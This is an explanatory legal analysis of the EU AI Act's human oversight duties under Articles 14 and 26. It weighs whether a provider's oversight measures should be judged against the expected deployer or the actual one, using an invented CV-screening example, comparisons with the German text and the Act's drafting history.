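# Objective and subjective tests for human oversight measures under the EU AI Act

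## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations start to apply in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, changed some provisions and postponed several dates. The Act aims to ensure a well-functioning single market for AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, imposes little on most AI systems, and places heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, the level just below the bans. One of these obligations is human oversight, which requires that someone be able to follow what a high-risk system is doing and to overrule or stop it.

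The company that develops the system must design it for human oversight, and the organisation that uses it must provide the person who oversees it. Article 14, the central provision, does not expressly specify whose circumstances determine whether these arrangements are good enough, and lawyers can read it in more than one way.

### Which systems, and who answers for them

One of the two routes into the high-risk category under Article 6 of the Act is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters among its examples. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a tool that ranks applicants on their career histories usually does.

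The other route is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes the one on medical devices. Two conditions must both hold. The AI system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third party to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery, where a failure of the software that guides the instruments would endanger the patient.

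Article 3 defines the parties involved. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the article with the July changes. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private, non-professional purposes. The software house that sells the CV sorter is therefore a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. For the surgical robot, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. An employer that builds a CV sorter for its own use is both, and a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought takes on the provider's obligations for the modified system.

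The Act refers to the people who oversee an AI system only as "natural persons". Here, "overseer" means anyone the deployer assigns to that task, such as a recruiter who reads a CV-sorting system's rankings or a surgeon at a surgical robot's console.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation.

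### What Article 14 requires of the provider

The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the consolidated text. The article is worded in terms of the system, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design and develop the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.

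Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a deployer uses the system as intended and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For example, the provider of a CV sorter has to examine its training data for bias, but if the tool still marks down applicants who took a career break, it is up to the recruiter to notice.

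Paragraph 3 concerns the means. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system, a phrase on which much of the later argument depends. They come in two types, and a provider may use either or both:

- measures that the provider builds into the system before sale or first use, where this is technically feasible;
- measures that the provider identifies before sale or first use and that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out.

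A screen that gives the reasons for a low score is a built-in measure, while a rule that a second recruiter rereads a sample of the rejected applications every week is a measure for the deployer to carry out. The provider must identify both in advance and describe them in the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires it to supply with every high-risk system. Without that description, a deployer would not know what the provider expected of it.

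Paragraph 4 is the most concrete part of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is a particular concern where the system gives recommendations for people to decide on;
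- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities differ in how far a provider can build them into a product. A provider can install a stop control and test it in the laboratory, though this takes some thought, since a surgical arm that freezes with an instrument inside the patient has halted without reaching a safe state. Awareness of automation bias is harder to build in. The provider can write a warning or design the screen so that a recruiter sees the CV before the score, but whether the recruiter stays alert at the end of a long day also depends on her, her training and her employer.

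### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Article 26 separately sets out the deployer's obligations (European Commission, *Article 26*). Under paragraph 1, deployers must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system in accordance with its instructions for use. Under paragraph 2, they must assign human oversight to natural persons who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. A hospital that assigns oversight of the surgical robot to a doctor who has never trained on it breaches paragraph 2, however good the robot is. The deployer's own standard depends on how demanding the word "necessary" is and how much freedom the deployer keeps to organise its staff.

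The two articles therefore depend on each other. The provider never meets most of the overseers, and the deployer had no part in designing the interface. The provider gives the deployer only the system and its instructions for use.

### How an EU product rule works

Article 14 belongs to a type of legislation that the EU has long used for goods such as medical devices and machinery. This legislation follows steps in a fixed order, which matters because most of them are complete before any particular deployer starts using the system.

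Legislators first set what a product must achieve and leave open how to engineer it. In the AI Act, these requirements make up Section 2 of Chapter III and cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14, on human oversight, therefore does not specify how many minutes an overseer should have per decision or how many hours of training.

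Harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write, are meant to supply that kind of detail. Once the Official Journal publishes the reference to a standard, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not apply them in full must document how else it complies. If the standards are not delivered, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption.

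The provider must then complete a conformity assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. For most Annex III systems, including the CV sorter, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Biometric systems need a notified body, an independent assessor, unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. For a surgical robot, the manufacturer follows the procedure in medical-device law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The provider does not repeat the assessment for each customer, but it must do so after a substantial modification, a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

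When the system passes the conformity assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and thereby assumes responsibility for compliance. It then affixes the CE marking to show that the system conforms. Systems provided digitally carry a digital marking. Importers and distributors must check for the marking before they pass the system on.

CE-marked AI systems can move freely within the Union because the same requirements apply in every member state. A Portuguese company with such a CV sorter, for example, does not need a new approval to sell it in Finland, and Finland generally cannot add its own oversight requirements. However, member states may keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI.

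Market surveillance begins once the system is on sale. National authorities can require a provider to demonstrate that its system conforms and to hand over the supporting documents. A provider with reason to think its system does not conform must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer with reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act defines must stop using it and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. For certain systems, chiefly those where one company or group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the supervisor.

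### When the duties begin

The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives their original start dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The standards and national authorities were not ready on time, and legislators fast-tracked the Omnibus to beat the first deadline. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

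The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Recital 40 of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies them to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Some CV sorters may therefore stay on the market for years without an Article 14 assessment.

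The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's consolidated text, as at 27 July 2026, labels passages that the Omnibus added or altered, and Article 14 has no such labels. The Omnibus amends Articles 11, 17, 25 and 27 but not 14 or 26, and the Osborne Clarke mark-up also shows no change in Article 26(1) and (2). The Omnibus did weaken a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee it for any individual. The requirement that overseers have the necessary competence and training did not change.

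The law is less settled for Annex I products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that specify where product law already gives equal or better protection. Those rules may limit how Article 14 applies, but not Article 26. The Act's regime no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

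### Whose situation counts

The duties have not started, so no authority has yet had to judge a breach of Article 14, but the difficulty is easy to foresee. A provider might sell the same CV sorter to two employers. For every applicant it would reject, the tool shows the reasons for the low score and a button to reinstate the applicant. At a large hospital group, six trained recruiters read these pages and overrule the tool several times a week. At a small haulage firm, one office manager has an afternoon to review 400 rejections, which leaves 36 seconds for each if she works four hours without a break. Nobody has explained to her what the scores mean.

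The hospital group and the haulage firm use the same software, with the same instructions and CE marking. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* outlines a commentary chapter on Article 14 by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law. Fink ties effective oversight to the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. By that standard, the hospital group probably has effective oversight and the haulage firm probably does not.

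The firm may well be in breach of Article 26(2), since its office manager lacks training and support. Whether the provider's measure was good enough under Article 14 is a separate question. An authority examining the measure would have to decide whether to judge it by the situation of the employers the provider could expect as customers or by that of the office manager with 400 applications in front of her.

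## The two tests defined

Under an objective test, an authority would judge the CV sorter's oversight measures by the kind of employer the provider should have had in mind when it designed the tool. Under a subjective test, it would judge them by the haulage firm itself. The Act uses neither term. They describe two ways of reading it, and no court or authority has yet ruled on which is right.

Under the objective test, an oversight measure is suitable if the expected deployer could use it to oversee the system effectively. The expected deployer is the kind of organisation that the provider should foresee from the system's intended purpose and market, so the provider cannot simply assume a convenient customer. The intended purpose depends partly on the sales material, so a provider that advertises its CV sorter to firms without a personnel department must expect such firms to buy it. An authority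 applying this test examines the measure once, and its finding holds for every buyer.

Under the subjective test, an oversight measure is suitable if the actual deployer can use it to oversee the system effectively, given its staff, workload, skills and setting. The authority has to examine the measure again for each deployer, and the same screen may be suitable at the hospital group but not at the haulage firm.

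Under the divided reading, an authority judges the provider by the objective test and the deployer by its actual circumstances, meaning whether its own staff can do the oversight in the time it gives them. The division reflects what each party controls. Psychologists trace automation bias partly to a system's design and partly to workload, training and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider controls only the design, the interface and the content of the instructions. They object that the provider has the duty to make overseers aware of the bias when the bias itself arises on the deployer's premises.

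The objective test fits a market in which one CE marking is valid for every customer, but the subjective test better serves an applicant who happens to apply to a worse-staffed firm.

### Whose circumstances, and how much protection

After an authority has chosen which deployer to look at, it must still decide how much protection the measure must deliver and whether that amount varies between deployers. These separate questions are easy to confuse because both seem to be about "context".

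In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) distinguish how effective oversight is from the minimum effectiveness that Article 14(1) requires. They add that the same oversight might count as effective in one context and not in another. This could mean that a hurried overseer gets less protection out of the same screen and so falls short of a fixed minimum, or that the minimum itself is lower where overseers have less time. Their examples do not support the second reading. They compare a factory robot, which may need a stop button, with a tool that assesses university applications, where it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output. The measures differ because of the system and its risks, not because of how many staff the deployer can afford. They expressly leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given context.

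The required protection can vary with risk, since Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the risks of the system. But applicants to the haulage firm and the hospital group face the same tool and could lose the same thing, a fair chance at a job, so the two cases differ only in the deployers' resources.

Some other provisions of the Act reduce the effort required of smaller providers but not the level of protection. Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for staying compliant. Paragraph 2 lets a small company run a simpler system, in proportion to its size. But according to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, providers must "in any event" respect the rigour and the level of protection that compliance requires. Microenterprises may simplify further, but the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 63* notes that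 they remain bound by Article 14. Both rules concern the provider's size, so they do not settle how an authority should treat a deployer that is short of recruiters.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is closer to a subjective test because what a company must do depends on the staff it has. The amended wording reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers and deployers to take account of their staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and of the context in which the system will be used.

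A subjective test can make the provider's task easier or harder. If an authority looks at the actual deployer and keeps the required protection fixed, a weak deployer makes the task harder, because the measure has to achieve the same result with less time and skill. The provider might have to simplify the screen, reduce the number of cases for review, supply training or turn the customer away.

If the authority instead lets the required protection fall with the deployer's means, the haulage firm can argue in its defence that it did what a firm of its size could do. The provider's duty shrinks as well, because a measure that achieves little at the haulage firm is enough there. Someone who favours a subjective test for the sake of applicants wants the first version, while someone who favours it out of sympathy for small businesses probably wants the second. Both could support "a subjective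 test" without noticing that they disagree about the result.

A subjective test can be easier on the provider than an objective one, even with the protection held constant. A deployer with six specialists might make good use of a bare numerical score that an ordinary recruiter could not interpret. Under a subjective test, a provider that sold only to that deployer could leave out the explanations, but the same product would fail an objective test if its intended purpose also covered ordinary recruiters.

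### Intentions and hindsight

The subjective test concerns the deployer's staffing, hours, skills and setting. "Subjective" does not refer here to a person's state of mind, such as knowing of a danger or meaning to cause harm, as it does in many areas of law. A provider and a deployer who both meant well could still fail the test.

Sterz and colleagues do include intentions in their account of effective oversight. They argue that an overseer needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings of people of colour has the first three but lacks the fourth. They find little direct equivalent of this last condition in the Act, which they describe as focused on actions. (They also call their approach "objective-first",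 but there "objective" means a goal, namely reducing risk.)

Tiredness and automation bias are harder to classify because they concern a person's mind. Under the subjective test, they count as working conditions. An authority would ask whether the office manager could realistically stay alert through 400 rejections, but would not need to decide whether she was to blame for losing concentration.

The date of assessment is independent of the choice of deployer. An authority that investigates two years after the sale may know that the tool marks down career breaks, or that the only trained recruiter has left. It can judge the measure by what the provider could have known before the sale, or by everything that has come to light since. Under an objective test with hindsight, a provider would be responsible for a shift in its market that it could not have predicted. Under a subjective test without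 hindsight, the authority would consider the firm's staff on the day of the sale and ignore a resignation six months later. Article 14(3) points towards the earlier date, since the provider must identify the measures before sale or first use.

Hindsight can also help the party under investigation. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any oversight arrangement afterwards as the best possible. They also leave open how often to retest oversight, for instance after a software update or a change of personnel. An update affects the provider under either test, but a change of personnel at one customer does so only under the subjective test.

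The expected deployer can also change as the provider hears from actual deployers. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. A provider that has heard from a dozen understaffed haulage firms can hardly argue that another such firm was unforeseeable.

### Two firms with the same CV-screening tool

The following example and its figures are invented. A provider sells a CV-screening tool to employers. Like the systems described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), it extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and produces a ranked shortlist for recruiters. Recruiters who read only the shortlist never see the applicants the tool wrongly left off. The provider therefore instructs deployers to have a trained recruiter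 spend three minutes reviewing each rejection.

The tool rejects 2,000 applicants a month at each of two firms. Reviewing them all takes each firm 100 hours. Firm A has 150 reviewer hours a month, and Firm B has 40, which leaves Firm B 72 seconds for each case.

To compare the protection that applicants receive, suppose that 100 of the 2,000 rejections are mistakes. A reviewer with three minutes per file spots 60% of the mistakes she reads, and a reviewer with 72 seconds spots 25%. Firm A then reinstates 60 wrongly rejected applicants a month, and firm B reinstates 25. If firm B instead gave three minutes each to 800 files picked at random and skipped the other 1,200, its reviewer would read about 40 of the mistakes and the firm would reinstate about 24 people, which is no improvement.

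Suppose also that an oversight measure has to reinstate at least 45 of the 100. The Act contains no such figure. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations until harmonised standards arrive. The European standard on human oversight was still in development when AESIA revised the guideline that December. Langer and colleagues describe the kind of study that could produce real figures, in which overseers work with a system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and correctly override. They caution that results from one setting may not carry over to another, so a good result at firm A might say little about firm B.

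Finally, suppose the provider markets the tool to employers with recruitment departments and states clearly how many hours the reviews take. The expected deployer then has the 100 hours.

| Test | Provider | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective test | Complies | Complies | In breach: the expected deployer would have 100 hours |
| Subjective test, protection fixed at 45 | Complies for A, in breach for B | Complies | In breach: it reinstates only 25 |
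| Subjective test, protection falls with means | Complies for both | Complies | Complies: it does what 40 hours allow |
| Divided reading | Complies | Complies | In breach: its actual reviews reinstate only 25 |

If the required level of protection is fixed, the subjective test puts the provider in breach for selling to firm B, even though it sold firm A exactly the same product. The provider and firm B are then both answerable for the same shortfall. If the required level instead falls with the deployer's means, every party has complied and nobody is answerable, even though firm B's applicants are 20 reinstatements short of the level that protects applicants elsewhere.

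The provider passes the objective test only because of how it marketed the tool. If its website had promised that any employer could use the tool without extra staff, firm B would have been an expected deployer, and the provider would have failed the objective test as well.

The objective test and the divided reading give the same results in the table, but they differ if a well-staffed deployer has unusually difficult work. Suppose firm A's applicants write in five languages, which the provider could not have foreseen, and a proper review takes six minutes. Firm A now needs 200 hours and has 150. If it keeps to the prescribed three minutes, it passes an objective test because it does what the expected deployer would do. Under the divided reading it is in breach, because its reviewers no longer have the time that its own applications require.

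Firm B's breach also depends on whether the Act obliges it to carry out the provider's oversight measures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that providers must specify these measures but deployers need not implement them. On that reading, ignoring the three-minute rule would not in itself be a breach, and an authority would have to rely on the duty to assign competent and properly supported overseers. The argument is open to challenge because deployers must use the system in accordance with its instructions, which describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3), in the European Commission's text, also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures. This suggests that firm B may choose who reviews the rejections and when, but may not skip the reviews.

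Now suppose the provider changes the tool so that it sends only the 800 most doubtful rejections each month for review. At three minutes each, these take 40 hours. That is all the review time firm B has, so it has none to spare if a reviewer falls ill. The other 1,200 applicants receive a rejection that no person has checked. Sterz and colleagues discuss this kind of preselection in hiring, with a tool that identifies applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair and unbiased, so that the overseer has far fewer cases to read.

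Both firms and the expected deployer can now manage 40 hours, so it makes no difference to the provider whose circumstances count. Only the protection is still in dispute. If the 800 cases contain 80 of the 100 mistakes, each firm reinstates 48 people and the measure is good enough for both. Compared with the original design, firm B's applicants gain 23 reinstatements and firm A's lose 12. If the 800 cases contain only 60 of the mistakes, each firm reinstates 36 people, and the provider fails under every test that keeps the protection fixed. The threshold is 75 mistakes among the 800 cases.

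Whether the tool can reach that threshold depends on what it treats as doubtful. A tool that consistently marks down career breaks may do so with great confidence, and those rejections would be among the 1,200 that nobody reads. Before selling the tool, the provider would therefore need to test thoroughly how it selects doubtful cases. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace a similar idea to the ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which preceded the Act and allowed intensive testing to compensate for weaker human supervision. The guidelines do not bind authorities applying Article 14.

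Firm A has 110 hours left after the new reviews. If the provider leaves the remaining 1,200 rejections open to inspection, firm A could read them all in another 60 hours and reinstate 60 people a month, as before. The instructions no longer require this, so under an objective test firm A may leave those rejections unread. But if the required protection can fall for a firm with few reviewers, it can presumably rise for a firm with many, and firm A might then have to read them.

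## What the wording of the Act supports

The wording of the Act modestly favours the objective test for the provider. Article 14 refers to "the deployer" without specifying which one, so the argument rests on details such as the tense of a verb or a qualifier that appears in one article but not in the next. The Act's 24 official language versions are also equally authentic, and a court has to find a reading that reconciles them. The German version, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), is a useful check, partly because it has two different words where the English has only "appropriate".

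### Effective oversight during use

Under Article 14(1), providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Providers design a system before they sell it, and "can" describes a capability. Sterz and colleagues read the paragraph this way and argue that oversight measures must be capable of reducing the risks. On this view, whether the CV sorter has that capability does not depend on who buys it, just as a car's brakes are still good when a driver fails to use them.

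The best reading against the objective test relies on the words about use. The actual deployer's staff are in charge of a system while it is running, so a rejected applicant could argue that nobody at the haulage firm can effectively oversee the tool and that the provider has therefore not met the requirement there. But paragraph 1 refers only to "natural persons", without tying them to any deployer. The words about use more naturally mean that oversight must be possible during operation, not just in a review afterwards. The paragraph therefore gives the objective test moderate support.

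Paragraph 2 also requires oversight to address the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a provider can work out both before it sells the system. Foreseeable misuse covers a lot, however. An employer that buys a CV sorter to save time and then skims the rejections is behaving predictably. If an authority counts that as foreseeable misuse, it can consider much of the haulage firm's situation under an objective test without investigating the firm.

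### Context of use

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and "context of use". Risks and autonomy are mostly properties of the product. Supporters of a subjective test are most likely to rely on "context of use", because for the haulage firm that context includes one untrained office manager and 400 files.

Supporters of the objective test can reply by citing Article 3(12), under which the provider specifies the context of use as part of the intended purpose. If "context of use" in Article 14(3) means the same context, the haulage firm's staffing is relevant only where the provider has described it or should have foreseen it. But Article 14(2) uses the defined term "intended purpose", and the legislators could have repeated that term in Article 14(3) if they had meant the intended context.

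Other provisions in the same part of the Act make the objective reading more likely. Article 10(4) requires training data to reflect the setting in which the provider intends people to use the system, and the German text refers to features "typical" of that setting. Article 9, which is more directly relevant, requires the provider to run a risk management system, a continuous process of finding and reducing the system's risks. In the English text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, paragraph 5 directs providers to consider the technical knowledge, experience and education of deployers, "the training to be expected by the deployer", and the "presumable context" of the intended use.

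The English wording is ambiguous. Training "expected by the deployer" could mean training that the deployer hopes to receive. "Expected" may also qualify only the training, in which case the knowledge, experience and education could be those of the actual deployer. The German wording is clear on both points. It uses "vom Betreiber erwartet werden können", which means what one can expect *of* the deployer, and the phrase covers technical knowledge, experience and level of education together. For "presumable" it uses "voraussichtlich", a word for forecasts, and an inspector who has visited the haulage firm has no need to presume its context.

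Article 9(5) therefore describes the expected deployer almost exactly, and it is the best textual evidence for the objective test. Article 8(1) connects it to human oversight. It requires providers to take account of the intended purpose, the generally acknowledged state of the art and the Article 9 risk management system when they comply with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. It would be odd if a provider had to plan for the probable deployer under Article 9 and an authority then judged the resulting measures against a different deployer.

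There are two replies to this argument. The first is that the legislators wrote "presumable" and "intended" in Article 9(5) but left both words out of Article 14(3), which may mean that they wanted a different context there. Arguments from such omissions are seldom decisive, particularly in a text that several institutions amended under time pressure. The second and better reply is that Article 9(5) requires only "due consideration". A provider that ignores the expected deployer breaches it, but a measure good enough for the expected deployer is not necessarily good enough under Article 14.

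Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The provider of the CV sorter cannot hire another reviewer for the haulage firm, but it could simplify the screen or send fewer cases for review, so it has some control over the risk from understaffing.

Article 14(3) also requires the provider to identify its measures before sale or first use, when a company selling a standard product to hundreds of employers cannot know their circumstances. When a company builds a system for one particular hospital, however, it can know the hospital's circumstances, and the expected and actual deployers are the same organisation, at least on the day of delivery.

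### Measures for the deployer to implement

Under Article 14(3)(b), the measures that the provider leaves to the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". Suppose the instructions for the CV sorter require a second recruiter to reread a sample of rejections every week, but the haulage firm has no second recruiter. On a subjective reading, the measure is not appropriate because the firm cannot carry it out. On an objective reading, it is appropriate as long as the employers the provider should expect to use the system have two people who can do the work.

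The singular in "the deployer" is weak evidence that the Act means one particular organisation, because legislation routinely uses the singular for a whole class. Article 13(2) uses the plural when it requires instructions that deployers can understand, but nobody would conclude that a provider may write instructions that deployers in general understand and one of its main customers does not.

The German version has "dazu geeignet [...], vom Betreiber umgesetzt zu werden". "Geeignet" means fit or suited for something. The German text also uses it for "appropriate" interface tools in Article 14(1), but in Article 14(4), where the English again has "appropriate", it uses "angemessen", which means adequate or in due proportion. Both words are terms in the proportionality test in German public law, where a measure is *geeignet* if it can help achieve its aim and *angemessen* if the burden it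 imposes is reasonable in relation to that aim. The first requirement is much easier to satisfy.

An authority that followed this distinction would check under point (b) only whether deployers can carry out the measure. It would assess whether the measure achieves enough under the opening words of paragraph 3 and the effectiveness requirement in paragraph 1. The weekly sample would easily pass under point (b), but the authority could still find that it catches too few mistakes. Fitness in this sense is a general quality of the measure, like the fitness of a medicine for home use, which favours the objective test. But something can also be fit for one user but not for another, as a ladder may be unfit for someone with a bad knee. Terms in EU legislation also have their own meaning, which is the same in all member states, so German constitutional doctrine cannot settle what "geeignet" means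 in the Act.

The grammar gives some support to a subjective reading. In both languages, the words about timing apply to the provider's choice of measures, while the requirement that the measures be appropriate has no stated time. A lawyer could therefore argue that a measure chosen before the sale must remain appropriate for each deployer throughout its use. The argument is possible but strained, since it would make the provider responsible for facts that arise only after it has chosen the measure.

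"Appropriate to be implemented by the deployer" in point (b) may simply distinguish measures that only a deployer can put into effect, such as a staff rota, from those that belong in the product, such as a stop control. If so, the phrase favours neither test. On its own, it therefore gives the objective test weak support.

### "As appropriate and proportionate"

Article 14(4) qualifies the overseers' five abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues conclude that a provider need not fully implement every item in every system and that an authority must assess the measures case by case. They also expect courts, in a dispute, to examine whether the particular design meets the overall requirement of effectiveness, whatever the technical standards provide. By "case" they could mean a type of system or one system in one workplace, but their comparison of a factory robot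 with a tool for university applications fits the first meaning better.

The text they quote is slightly longer than the one now in force. It includes the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", but the last three words are missing from the German text of 14 May 2024 and from the European Commission's current English version. Their deletion removes a good argument for the subjective test, since a deployer's staffing is plainly a circumstance. But it is weak evidence of what the legislators intended, because Parliament had already approved the Act in March and the deletion was probably part of the final tidying of the text.

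Without "the circumstances", it is unclear what the abilities must be proportionate to. The German version suggests an answer, because it uses "angemessen" for both "appropriate" in paragraph 4 and "commensurate" in paragraph 3, which links the two paragraphs more closely than the English does. The abilities would then have to be proportionate to the factors in paragraph 3, which are risks, autonomy and context of use, and do not include a deployer's budget. Paragraph 4 also implements paragraphs 1 to 3, so "proportionate" can hardly excuse a provider from the minimum in paragraph 1. The text therefore gives very little support to the version of the subjective test in which the required protection falls with the deployer's means.

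The rest of the sentence gives more support to a subjective test that keeps the protection fixed. The provider must supply the system "to the deployer" in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can do the five things. In German these are the people to whom the deployer *has assigned* oversight ("übertragen wurde"), which sounds like identifiable members of staff. When the provider supplies the system, it is dealing with a particular customer and could ask who will do the reviews, then adjust the settings and offer training. Article 9(5) also mentions training for deployers, where appropriate. On this reading, a provider that sells the CV sorter to the haulage firm without asking any questions has not supplied the system properly.

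The argument is fair for systems that a provider installs at the customer's premises, such as the surgical robot. For software that an employer buys online and starts using the same day, it would require a sales interview that the Act does not describe. The argument also does not cover later events, such as a trained recruiter resigning. The German past tense is probably a drafting habit, because deployers often assign overseers after delivery.

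German legal writers have also asked whether the standard is clear enough to apply. Sven Hetmank and Philip Meinel published a critical article on Article 14 in the journal *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht* in 2024. According to TU Dresden's announcement, *Neue Veröffentlichung "Menschliche Aufsicht in der KI-VO"* (2024), they focus on how clear and comprehensible the provision's requirements are and on the resulting difficulties for providers and deployers. Meinel also wrote with Sterz and colleagues, who openly doubt that the standard is clear enough. They describe paragraph 4 as a loose collection of items at different levels of abstraction, in which a stop button is very concrete but an understanding of the system's limitations leaves much room for interpretation. They add that standards based on such a vague text may not survive legal scrutiny.

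### The two-person rule

In Article 14(5), the legislators wanted a fixed measure and spelled it out. The provision applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

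The number of people required does not depend on the deployer. A stadium operator that compares visitors' faces with a list of banned supporters needs two people at the gate on a quiet day as well as for a cup final. A small club cannot argue that one person is proportionate to its means. The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where Union or national law, not the provider or deployer, considers the requirement disproportionate.

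Unlike paragraph 5, paragraphs 3 and 4 contain no numbers and no exceptions, so the legislators must have wanted oversight measures under those paragraphs to vary. This difference does not show what the measures should vary with. A provider that adapts its measures to the risks and the expected deployer already has the flexibility that paragraph 5 removes.

Paragraph 5 supports the subjective side on one point. The provider's measures must "ensure" that the deployer does not act on an unverified match, whereas under paragraph 4 the provider only has to enable the overseers. The provider of a biometric system is thus responsible, at least in part, for what happens at the actual deployer. It can meet much of this responsibility through design, for instance if the system releases a match only after two people have logged in and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system to record who they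 were. But a log-in screen cannot verify that the second person is competent, so an authority would have to check the stadium's actual staff. The legislators could have used "ensure" in paragraph 4 too if they had wanted the same responsibility for every high-risk system.

Even this rule differs between languages. The English text forbids action "on the basis of" an unverified identification, while the German forbids it only when based *solely* on that identification ("allein aufgrund"). A steward who has also checked the visitor's identity card might therefore need a second colleague under the English wording but not under the German.

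### From the leaked draft to the final text

The drafting history favours the divided reading. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) compares the Commission's official proposal of April 2021 with a leaked version dated January. The leaked draft required providers to specify organisational measures for deployers, then called "users", and required deployers to follow them. One of these measures had to ensure that overseers could decide against using the system without fear of negative consequences. A software company would have had to prescribe part of its customers' internal management, including how they treated a recruiter who often disagreed with the tool.

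The Commission dropped this approach in the official proposal and emphasised the user's freedom to organise its own resources. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the change a volte-face. They also found that the competence, training and authority of overseers appeared only in the recitals, the non-binding introductory paragraphs that explain a law. The user's only duty on human oversight was to follow the provider's instructions. If a provider took a legal risk and wrote undemanding instructions, the user could escape liability by following them.

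The Council and Parliament closed part of this gap. Sterz and colleagues trace the requirement of competence and training from Recital 48 of the proposal, through the Council's and Parliament's versions of Article 29, to what is now Article 26. The legislators made it a duty of the deployer rather than a general duty of the provider under Article 14, which repeats it only for the two people who verify a biometric match. This suggests that they regarded the quality of a deployer's staff as mainly the deployer's responsibility.

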